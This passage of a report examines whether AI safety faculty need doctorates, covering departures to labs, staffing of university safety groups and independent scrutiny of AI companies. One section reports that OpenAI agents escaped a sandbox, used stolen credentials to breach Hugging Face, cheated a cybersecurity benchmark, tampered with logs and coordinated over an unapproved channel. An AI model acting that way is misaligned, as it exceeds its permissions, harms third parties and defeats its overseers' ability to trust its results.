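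Some of these people have not resigned. Jain took academic leave, and when Zhang's article appeared it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or go on full leave. At Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A list of moves therefore overstates permanent losses. But Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

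For a small group, a professor's leave can be worse in the short term than a resignation, because the department can't offer the post to someone else. The students need another supervisor, and nobody knows whether to admit new ones. If the professor returns, though, the university gets back someone who has seen how a frontier lab works and can teach it.

Universities and companies used to avoid this choice more often by sharing staff. Before ChatGPT, many labs let established academics keep a part-time university post and continue training students. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), professors disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, but their data end too early to settle the disagreement.

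Not everyone who gets an offer accepts it, as the title of Frazier's (2026) article, *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, shows. But nobody publishes a list of professors who stayed, so the stories about departures in 2026 can't show what share of safety faculty has left. Losing ten professors every year would shrink a field of a hundred, while losing ten over a decade would have little effect.

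### Whether a doctorate takes too long

Someone who starts an American doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes 5.5 years will finish in early 2033. After a two-year postdoc, they could become a professor in 2035, and their own first student would graduate in about 2040. Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to match or exceed human researchers well before then. On that view, the most important decisions will come during the first person's doctorate, and they would do more good by joining a safety team now.

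The strength of the argument depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive very early. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI changes so much that safety work begun afterwards comes too late. The new professor appointed after 7.5 years then has a 45 per cent chance of being in time, and the professor's first graduate, after 13 years, has a 25 per cent chance. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, these figures fall to 19 per cent and less than 6 per cent. Nobody knows the right number, and people who have thought hard about it disagree widely.

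This arithmetic leaves out the work that students do during the doctorate. A student in a good safety group may publish useful work in the second year, and can leave if a more urgent job comes up. Working at a company instead would not shorten the five years that Gleave thinks a research lead needs. The loss from a doctorate is the difference between what someone does as a student and what they would have done elsewhere, plus any time spent on courses, teaching and papers that matter only for the degree. A student whose supervisor works on something else could lose most of the five years.

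Someone who is confident that time is short and has a good offer from a safety team has a strong reason to take it. But it would be risky for the field if everyone made that choice. If AI progress turns out slower than expected, and nobody started a doctorate in 2027 because it seemed pointless, universities will be short of safety professors in 2035 and will need most of another decade to train them. The people who do start doctorates don't all need to agree about how likely slow progress is, since some will prefer university life anyway.

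Short timelines strengthen the case for waiving the requirement for experienced people. The engineer with the £500,000 proposal could start a university group in 2027. If she first has to earn a doctorate and work as a postdoc, she starts in 2035, and the odds above apply to her. But the waiver would not shorten her students' degrees. Her first doctoral student would still finish in about 2033, so if time is short, the group's early results would have to come from her, her research staff, and the work students do during their degrees. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason to make her a professor than to have her train future professors.

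### How much of the shortage the requirement causes

If every computer science department dropped the doctorate requirement, the number of vacancies would stay the same. *Late retirement, early careers* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) models faculty openings as coming from professors who leave and from new posts that a university creates when it expands. The supply of qualified people affects who gets a post and how old they are when they get it, but it does not create posts. If a department gives its one opening to an engineer without a doctorate, the safety group may benefit, but the university has no more professors than if it had hired someone with a doctorate.

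*Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for professors who specialise in the philosophy of AI, at a time when most humanities scholars can hardly find a job. Philosophy has long had more people with PhDs than posts, and some of them were ready to work on AI. Universities' willingness to pay had therefore limited hiring in this field, and the doctorate requirement probably ruled out few candidates.

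Pay and equipment make academic posts in computing harder to fill. Searches fail most often because candidates turn down the offer, and removing the doctorate requirement would not make those offers more attractive. Engineers without doctorates can also earn high salaries. Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing an AI paper was associated with moving to a top company, whether or not the person had a PhD. A lab engineer who became a lecturer would take about the same pay cut as a lab scientist with a doctorate.

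She would also lose most of her computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, according to Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, and no university can come close to that. Some safety research, such as theory or experiments on small open models, needs little computing, so people who do it have less reason to leave academia. A waiver would let people who study the largest models become professors, but they could not do that research at a university.

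For some people, the requirement probably is the main obstacle. Researchers at safety nonprofits and independent researchers living on grants have often already turned down company salaries, and a permanent post with students might appeal to them a good deal. MATS alone has trained hundreds of researchers, and universities would need only a few of them. If departments created one extra post a year for every hundred safety professors and gave it to someone without a doctorate, the doubling time in the starting case would fall from 27 years to 22. That would nearly offset the extra departures to industry in the earlier calculation.

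Appointing a professor without a doctorate increases numbers because it adds a post, and a university with the money for that post could usually find someone with a doctorate to fill it. The requirement itself holds numbers down only when a university wants to fill a post in AI safety, no acceptable applicant with a doctorate will take it, and someone without one would. That must happen occasionally, especially in narrow subjects where labs have more expertise than universities, but it is unlikely to explain most of the current shortage.

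The doctorate requirement could slow growth more if money for safety posts arrived suddenly. Suppose a donor paid for 50 new chairs over three years. The doctoral students already in safety groups could fill only some of them, and the next intake would graduate too late. Departments would have to consider professors in neighbouring subjects, company researchers with doctorates, and people without doctorates. A machine learning theorist might suit a chair in alignment theory very well, but the best candidate for a chair in testing frontier models might not have a doctorate.

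To estimate the effect properly, researchers would need to know how many people without doctorates applied for each safety post, at what stage the committee rejected them, and whether the post then went unfilled. Departments rarely publish this information.

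## How university safety groups use people without doctorates

Many university safety groups publish lists of their members. Most of the listed members without a doctorate are students working towards one. The others are mainly engineers, research assistants and managers, who tend to have short contracts on projects that somebody else leads.

### Who works in five university groups

Stanford's Center for AI Safety is the largest of the five groups below. Its *Our People* page lists 73 people, but the centre defines safety broadly, and four of its students work on lunar navigation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has the most research staff. Five of the ten professors on CHAI's *Our People* page work at other universities. OATML, the machine learning group that Yarin Gal leads at Oxford, studies medicine and astronomy as well as AI safety.

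The two German groups are small and new. One is Maksym Andriushchenko's group (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *AI Safety and Alignment*), and Florian Mai leads the other at the University of Bonn (mAI alignment lab, *team*).

| Group | Professors and group leaders | Postdocs and fellows | Students | Research staff and engineers | Managers and support staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Stanford | 21 | 10 | 39 | 0 | 3 |
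| CHAI, Berkeley | 10 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| OATML, Oxford | 2 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| AI Safety and Alignment, Tübingen | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| mAI alignment lab, Bonn | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Oxford figures include associate members. CHAI also has 13 interns, and one of the two Bonn students is a master's student who works as an assistant.

The professors, postdocs and fellows almost certainly all have doctorates. Apart from the 83 students and the interns, at most 11 people might not have one: six at CHAI, three at Stanford and two at Oxford.

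All five groups have leaders with doctorates, though not all of these leaders are senior. Andriushchenko finished his doctorate in 2024 and already has four doctoral students. Mai founded his lab in January 2025 as part of a larger one headed by Professor Lucie Flek, according to the mAI alignment lab, and Flek helps supervise his doctoral student. Elsewhere in Europe, Lukas Galke Poech, who is setting up the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab at the University of Southern Denmark, also has a PhD, as does Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment group in Prague. Kulveit's is in physics, according to his MATS profile. Someone with a doctorate can start a small group within a year or two if a professor or an institute will host them.

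CHAI is the clearest example of how university safety groups use people without doctorates. Its senior scientist Jonathan Stray studies recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and articles people see. He lists master's degrees in computer science and journalism, and used to be an editor at the Associated Press. Ian Baker, an engineer with more than two decades in software, works with him. Two research associates have worked on making AI policy and legislation easier to follow. The title of research fellow seems to go only to people with PhDs.

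Caspar Oesterheld was assistant director of Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab during his PhD, according to his MATS profile, and now works at Redwood Research. CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* describes another centre at Carnegie Mellon, which tries to identify safety problems that today's systems do not yet show. This work probably needs less engineering than training and testing models, so the centre has less reason to hire people for their industry experience.

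These pages are a poor source on degrees. An engineer may describe twenty years of work without mentioning university, so a page that lists no doctorate is weak evidence that the person lacks one. Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* names Kulveit and four colleagues in Prague without giving anyone's degree. The pages also go out of date. CHAI still describes Johannes Treutlein as a first-year student, although he has worked at Anthropic since 2024, and Stanford still lists Sanmi Koyejo, who joined Meta in July. The pages seldom show who pays each person. CHAI is unusual in mentioning that a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, employs the assistant to CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell.

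### Jobs open to people without a doctorate

In August 2026 Oxford advertised for a research assistant to join OATML and work on topics such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). It asked for a master's degree, or one close to completion, and offered £35,681 to £39,424 a year (University of Oxford, *Research Assistant on AI Safety*, 2026). The assistant reports to Gal and to Lin Li, a postdoc. The job is more than a support role, since Oxford wanted someone able to produce publishable research.

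The contract ends on 1 October 2027, and Oxford will extend it only if a project review goes well and there is money. Applications closed on 11 September 2026, so the job will last less than 13 months unless it is extended. The short contract is awkward for anyone who wants to go on to a doctorate. Most American programmes close applications in December for the following autumn, so an assistant who started in November would have to apply within weeks, before Gal or Li had seen much work to describe in a reference. By the next December, the contract would be over. Two earlier assistants, whom the University of Oxford's *Group Members* lists for 2019–2020 and 2020–2021, also seem to have stayed for about a year each.

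UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025) required only a bachelor's degree and offered $63,500 to $70,700 for a twelve-month post at CHAI, with a possible extension. The specialist would help with a book on extinction risk from AI by reviewing scientific literature, finding historical sources and checking facts. CHAI expected the specialist to use AI research tools and independently check any claims the tools produced. The specialist could learn a lot about the field, but would probably finish the year without a first-author paper.

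The pay is about what a MATS fellow would get over a full year. It is more than a computer science doctoral student gets at Harvard, but the student is working towards a degree.

Research engineers build and run the software for experiments, so students don't each have to write their own. CHAI lists two former research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, who both worked there from 2018 to 2021. Wild had a master's in analytics and moved to Google. Wang later completed a master's at ETH Zurich.

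Programme managers are the other main group of staff without doctorates. They handle budgets, events and recruitment, and can have considerable influence over what a safety group gets done. They can move to a nonprofit more easily than to a faculty post, because their work rarely produces papers. Rosie Campbell, who has a master's in computer science, was CHAI's assistant director before she worked at OpenAI, and is now managing director of the nonprofit Eleos AI Research.

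### Why these jobs seldom lead to running a group

Short contracts cause much of the difficulty for assistants without doctorates. Someone on a one-year contract usually can't lead a three-year project or be a doctoral student's main supervisor, because the job has to last as long as the work. Extensions don't solve this. After two of them, an assistant may have worked at the university for three years without ever having three years left on a contract.

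Job grades are another obstacle to supervising doctoral students. Oxford's research assistant job is at grade 6, and its science division lets research staff co-supervise doctoral students if they are at grade 8 or above. The research jobs in between, at grade 7, usually go to postdocs. At Berkeley, specialists can rise through several ranks, but none gives them the Academic Senate membership that a main supervisor in CHAI's department needs.

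Under British law, an employee normally becomes permanent after four years on successive fixed-term contracts, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. But a university can still make a permanent researcher redundant when the grant runs out, and few research assistants stay for four years.

Five of the 22 people on CHAI's alumni list, all former doctoral students or postdocs, became assistant professors at MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Oregon State and the University of Southern California. None of the former engineers and managers on the list has a faculty post, though Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran CHAI's partnerships, later started a doctorate at Oxford. The sample is small, and the engineers may never have wanted to be professors.

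People with doctorates get short contracts too. Berkeley's research staff jobs that require a PhD also last a year, as does the alignment postdoc in the University of Pennsylvania's *Job Opening*. But a postdoc can spend the year applying for fellowships and faculty posts that a research assistant can't get.

Former CHAI staff and interns have found it easier to lead organisations outside universities. Beth Barnes joined CHAI's first group of interns in 2017 and later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The only degree listed in her entry is a computer science degree from Cambridge.

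### Ways round the requirement

Someone without a doctorate can still get some of what a professor has. The times in the table are rough estimates, and universities differ a lot.

| Route | Who decides | Time to arrange | What it gives | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor of practice | The department and a dean or appointments committee | Six months to a year | A salary, a senior title and sometimes PI status | Tenure, and often the right to be main supervisor |
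| Honorary or visiting post | Usually the head of department | Weeks to a few months | An affiliation, colleagues and access to the library | A salary |
| Doctorate by publication | The university's degree committee and examiners | About a year, once the papers exist | A doctorate that other universities recognise | A job |
| A professor as named PI | The professor, the university and the funder | Six months to a year | A salary and perhaps daily control of the research | Control of the grant |
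| Independent institute working with a university | The institute's board and donors | Months, but years to qualify for UKRI grants | Control over hiring and topics | The power to award degrees |

Universities appoint professors of practice for their achievements outside academia. They tend to look for a long and visible career, so the title would suit a former head of a company's safety team better than the engineer with the £500,000 proposal. The contract is usually for a fixed term, and the job may be mostly teaching.

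An honorary post is much easier to get. Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, is a visiting scholar at Berkeley, and his profile lists no doctorate. In Britain, an honorary post can occasionally help its holder apply for research funding, because UKRI accepts some honorary positions in place of an employment contract. These posts work best for people paid by a nonprofit, but the university promises very little and can let the post lapse.

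The doctorate by publication may be the best choice for a researcher who already has several first-author papers. It satisfies a written PhD requirement anywhere, and it still counts after the researcher changes jobs or falls out with a professor. The candidate must identify their own contribution to each co-authored paper, which can be difficult in machine learning, and confidential company work does not help. Many British universities also limit the degree to their own staff or graduates. This gives the engineer a reason to take a research staff job that would not otherwise advance her career, because at the right university she could submit her papers while working there. The degree alone would not make her a strong candidate, but departments could no longer reject her for lacking it.

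Relying on a professor as principal investigator is probably the most common arrangement, and funders encourage it. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave its first major grant, $500,000, to Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Professor Vincent Conitzer leads, and another funder added $3 million. CAIF's *Announcements* invited applications from postdocs and prospective doctoral students. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, directs applicants to a list of possible faculty mentors in its *ai safety community* and offers professors money for students and postdocs. Donors can quickly check a professor's record and expect the university to look after the money, so an engineer who wants to benefit from this funding has to find a professor first.

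A university group can avoid some hiring constraints by working with people employed elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Fellow* describes a one-year post run with Cornell and FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's safety nonprofit. The fellow belongs to the research team and also works among FAR.AI's researchers, who can guide the project without needing jobs at Carnegie Mellon. A charity can also employ someone to work inside a university group, as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does for CHAI, so the group doesn't have to go through the university's hiring process.

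Such institutes may still choose leaders with doctorates. Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators to join ELLIS Institute Tübingen in 2025* announced two group leaders who would also be affiliated with the local Max Planck institute and the AI centre. Both have doctorates. An institute that wants its students to get degrees has to work with a university, which is easier if its group leaders meet the university's conditions for supervising.

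### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an unusual group inside a conventional Oxford department. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and other subjects. They studied threats to human survival, AI, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Ough calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

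The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attracted its own donors, including Elon Musk, who gave it £1 million for AI research in 2015. But it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its contracts. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement.

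Anders Sandberg, a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns in it that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes him on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", as well as his admission in the report that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics.

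Neither complaint is about doctorates. The freeze applied to hiring in general, and FHI's best-known researchers had ordinary academic credentials. Bostrom has a doctorate in philosophy and Sandberg has one in computational neuroscience. FHI is therefore better evidence about the risks of depending on a host than about the PhD requirement. When most contracts are fixed-term, a hiring freeze can empty a group without anyone being sacked. Donations don't protect a group if the faculty can stop it from raising or spending them.

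The public record is one-sided. Oxford thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the closure in its statement, which is reproduced in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The faculty may have had good reasons it chose not to publish.

Some of FHI's work continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside FHI and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Kulveit, a former FHI research fellow, co-founded the group in Prague.

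### Whether universities should create more of these posts

The main advantage of hiring people without doctorates is speed. Oxford advertised a research assistant job in August, closed applications a month later and wanted someone to start immediately. Training a new safety professor takes seven or eight years, so a group that has just won a grant can get much more done in the next two years by hiring an experienced engineer than by waiting for its students to become professors.

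People in these posts also bring knowledge that a doctorate does not provide. Baker says he aims to bring the software industry's best engineering practices to academic research on alignment. Stray's years in newsrooms are useful for studying how software selects the news. Someone from a frontier lab would know what goes wrong when a company trains a large model, which few doctoral students have seen.

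Universities can also widen their expertise by hiring people with doctorates in other subjects, and they seem more comfortable doing that than hiring people without doctorates. In Inside Higher Ed in October 2026, for example, Palmer described the growing demand for philosophers of AI. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher on its faculty, describes working with colleagues in software and language technology as well as philosophy. CHAI has three philosophy professors among its affiliates. A philosopher hired as a professor can take doctoral students and vote on appointments even if they have never trained a model, while an engineer who has trained many may get a one-year contract. But hiring more philosophers doesn't meet the need for engineers, because philosophers can't do the engineers' work.

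The engineer also depends heavily on one professor. The professor often both decides whether to extend her contract and writes her next reference, so disagreeing about the research is risky. If the professor leaves for a company, the university may have no other project for her, and her job could end with the grant.

An engineer in a safety group also has weaker standing in the department. Research staff usually have no vote when a department appoints professors, so adding ten more engineers to safety groups would not change who decides whether the next advert asks for a doctorate.

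None of this matters much to a recent graduate who wants to try research for a year before choosing a career, or to an engineer who doesn't want to run anything. The posts are harder to defend when a university fills them one year at a time for work it expects to last ten years. This saves money, but each new engineer has to learn the group's software from scratch, and the most experienced ones leave for companies.

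Some British universities, starting with University College London in 2012, employ research software engineers in a central team that works for many research groups. Several grants cover the cost, so a job can outlast any one of them, and the team has its own senior posts. A few safety groups could share engineers in the same way. That would give people without doctorates a career inside a university, though mostly working on questions that professors had chosen. For one of them to lead a group at Oxford, for example, the university would have to appoint them to one of the permanent senior research posts that its supervision rules already recognise, and pay their salary whenever no grant covered it.

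## What the requirement means for independent scrutiny of AI companies

Independent scrutiny is the examination of an AI company's models or safety claims by people the company does not employ or control. University safety groups can do this as well as train researchers. Some of the most detailed scrutiny in 2026 came from nonprofits that do not require their researchers to have a doctorate, although tenured professors seem well placed to do it because an AI company cannot fire them.

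### What outside researchers need

To check a model from outside the company, researchers need to know how such models work and have access to run it, ideally before its release and with its safeguards off. Large experiments take computing power and money. The researchers must then be free to publish what they find, and lawmakers or regulators have to take it seriously.

| What they need | Does a doctorate matter? | What matters more |
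|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Not formally, outside universities | Experience of training and testing large models |
| Access to models | Only through the affiliation that a post brings, and a nonprofit can provide one too | The company's consent, or a law |
| Computing power | Only through the grants that a post makes possible | Money |
| Money | Directly for some fellowships and early-career grants, seldom for private donations | An organisation to receive it |
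| Freedom to publish | Only through a tenured post | Who employs the researcher, and what the researcher has signed |
| Standing with lawmakers | Somewhat, as a sign of expertise | Reputation, and perhaps ties to industry |

Only some funding, such as the NSF's CAREER award, strictly requires a doctorate. Otherwise, the degree matters mainly because universities want it before giving someone a permanent post. Organisations that can provide access and salaries without a professorship need not require one.

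### Evaluators that hire without the degree

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded, measures what AI systems can do on their own and whether they can evade monitoring. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model only seems to share its developers' aims and can escape their oversight. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit with about 20 staff, builds tools for working out why models behave as they do. AISI tests models for the British government.

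None of these five adverts lists a degree among its requirements: the research post in METR (2026), Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, and the government-run AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The description of METR's tests comes from METR's *Careers*.

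| Employer and date | What it asks for | How it tests applicants | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2026 | An "experienced executor/contributor" who knows frontier machine learning research | Some mix of work tests, interviews and a trial of about two days | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Apollo Research, October 2025 | "We don't require a formal background or industry experience" | A take-home test of about 2.5 hours and three technical interviews | £100,000–£200,000 |
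| Transluce, 2026 | "Deep domain knowledge in some area of ML research" | Not stated | $250,000–$500,000 |
| AISI, model transparency, June 2026 | A record of "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions" | Technical assessment and research interview | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |
| AISI, biological models, September 2026 | "Computational biology expertise" and hands-on work with biological models | Take-home test and technical interview | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |

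These employers can still have strict requirements. The engineer who runs METR's cloud systems needs at least eight years' professional experience. AISI's biology researchers must pass two levels of security vetting, one normally requiring about five years' residence in Britain and the other about ten. A biologist with a doctorate who moved to Britain last year would probably not qualify.

A job advertised without a degree requirement may still go to someone with a PhD. Many evaluators have PhDs, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded Transluce, is a Berkeley professor. But people without doctorates can reach senior positions in these organisations. Joseph Bloom, the former MATS fellow, leads the AISI team that was recruiting in June.

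The engineer with eight years at a frontier lab could apply to METR or AISI now. The bottom of METR's salary range is about four times the most Berkeley offered for its specialist post. AISI expected to pay most recruits to Bloom's team £85,000 to £95,000, more than twice what Oxford offered its research assistant. If universities opened their lectureships to people like her, they would compete with these employers as well as with the labs, and some of the people they hired would already have been doing independent scrutiny.

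### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and look for information they needed for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI and outside investigators each published an investigation on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

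One of the outside reports was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to form their own view of what the agents had done and why. OpenAI let Cotra in although she has no doctorate.

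The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

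Assuming eight-hour days, the three investigators had about seven minutes for each agent over six days, so they relied on AI to analyse the transcripts. In a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that the investigators had used the same model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If that model was hiding the agents' bad behaviour, it could have left out the worst of it. This is a good reason to doubt that the investigators found everything, but it casts little doubt on the cheating they did find.

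OpenAI also controlled the length of the visit. It planned for two days, then invited the investigators back twice to look at more data and run more experiments. It could redact their report, though Wijk and colleagues state that they note any redaction important to their conclusions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own findings.

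### An index of 30 agents

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer at Cambridge and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, records what developers had disclosed about the design, abilities and safety of 30 prominent AI agents. The researchers used public documents and asked the developers for corrections. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders.

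Staufer's team needed nobody's permission, so it could include companies that would never have given an investigator access. It could also compare 30 products on the same questions, which makes it harder for any one developer to claim that its silence is normal. But it could only record what companies disclosed. A developer that tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private would look the same as one that did no tests.

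The METR and Redwood investigators could read the agents' messages to one another, but only at one company, OpenAI, and only for as long as it allowed. They published about six weeks after the events. A university's lawyers would probably have wanted time to negotiate the confidentiality terms, even though a professor might well have been free in August.

Neither project required a doctorate. A nonprofit could have compiled the index, and OpenAI could have invited a professor to investigate. METR's advantage was that it had already evaluated unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI knew how METR's staff worked and whether they could keep information confidential.

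### What the labs' access programmes ask for

The labs run programmes to help outsiders study their models, and these generally require an affiliation rather than a degree. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000, valid for a year, for nonprofits and for researchers with "an active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization". A first-year doctoral student can qualify, and so could an engineer at METR with no degree. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with little money to apply. Someone working alone might not qualify, but would miss out on at most $1,000, because the credits are only for models that anyone can pay to use.

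Anthropic's similar programme for safety research excluded "any nonpublic or experimental models" in 2025. Researchers therefore could not use either programme to check a model before its release, whatever degrees they held.

Affiliation matters more when a company restricts who can use a model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to show "Verifiable identity, organizational affiliation, and authority to apply on behalf of the organization". A biologist without an employer can't pay for access instead.

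The labs' fellowships have even looser qualification requirements. For its 2026 safety fellowship, OpenAI prioritized "research ability, technical judgment, and execution over specific credentials". It told applicants "You don't need a PhD", according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*. But applicants needed a reference, and fellows would not get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

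Access to models before release usually comes through an agreement between a lab and an organisation. Apollo Research tests models for several labs before deployment. AISI's staff can use unreleased models from more than one company and, for some projects, read the step-by-step reasoning the models produce. A professor who wants this access could try to negotiate it, but might find it easier to collaborate with AISI.

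Some useful work can be done on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's examples of projects for Bloom's team include experiments on these models, and university groups can do the same experiments if they have enough computing power. But the supply of open models depends partly on universities. One of Sanmi Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta, according to Zhang. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, fears that more departures to companies with closed models will weaken open AI in the West.

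### Expert panels and audits

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI models and warn it about serious risks. Members need expertise in AI and "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", but the Act does not mention a degree. A METR engineer without one could meet both conditions, while a professor on leave to work at Anthropic would fail the second. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a seat on the panel could lead to better access to models than a professorship does.

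Regulators also buy expertise from organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in its *Research Engineer* advert that it is the main developer of harmful manipulation evaluations for the EU's AI Office. The office therefore relies on an organisation that does not list a degree among its hiring criteria.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI safety, and governments choose its advisers. Most of the people he and the governments have picked are established academics, but the first edition's writers included doctoral students such as Stephen Casper, who was then at MIT and is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School. Being at a good university and knowing the subject mattered more than having a PhD.

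Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Somebody will have to decide who is competent to do them. Financial auditors qualify through professional examinations and supervised practice, without a doctorate, and AI auditors could eventually do the same. No examination in AI auditing has that standing yet, so it will be somewhat tempting to use degrees instead because they are easy to check. Requiring a doctorate would be a mistake, since it would exclude some of the people who already do this work.

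*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that a friend of Casper's who works on Capitol Hill told him lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. This is one person's secondhand impression, but if it is true, a professor may gain more influence by consulting for Google than by publishing another paper. Casper responded by announcing in May that he would never work for a big technology company.

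Researchers can also keep an academic reputation after moving to industry. Chad Jones, the Stanford economist now on leave at Anthropic, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, and Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert. He needed a doctorate to become a professor and built his standing over decades in that job, but he no longer has to be at a university to use it.

### Whether professors are harder to silence

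On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three had already published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups giving their side.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns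 or speaking out", but did not explain them further.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may reasonably protect some secrets, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for a good reason. But staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outsiders may be more careful about what they tell the next investigator. The three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly.

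Korbak's doctorate from the University of Sussex offered no protection. Tenure would have protected Korbak, at least from OpenAI, because a university can dismiss a tenured professor only after a formal process and for serious reasons, which don't include displeasing an AI company. This is the best argument for having universities do some of the scrutiny, but the protection comes from the job rather than the degree. Most people in a university safety group don't have it, because students, postdocs and research engineers don't have tenure.

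The drawback is that a professor would not have had anything comparable to tell METR. The people who know most about a company's models work for the company, which can fire them. METR's staff are somewhere between professors and company employees, because OpenAI can't fire them but can decline to invite them back.

Professors who join a company can lose the freedom to publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He would not name the companies. Carson now chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

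Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Frazier of the University of Texas worry that if professors and students keep leaving for AI labs, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. In their September essay in Lawfare on why they turned down the labs, they describe a "Silicon Tower" in which expertise, and the power that comes with it, is increasingly concentrated. People inside the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Chandar and Frazier also cite an OpenAI figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour.

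This is a strong argument for having experts outside the companies, but it also suggests that those experts will struggle to keep up. A professor who stays at Stanford remains independent but falls months behind. Someone who worked at a lab for several years and then moved to a university would be independent and, at least for a while, better informed, though a confidentiality agreement might limit what they could publish. If Gonzalez is right, though, few of the professors now on leave will come back. Lab engineers who want to leave could provide some of this expertise, but most universities would want them to have a doctorate first.

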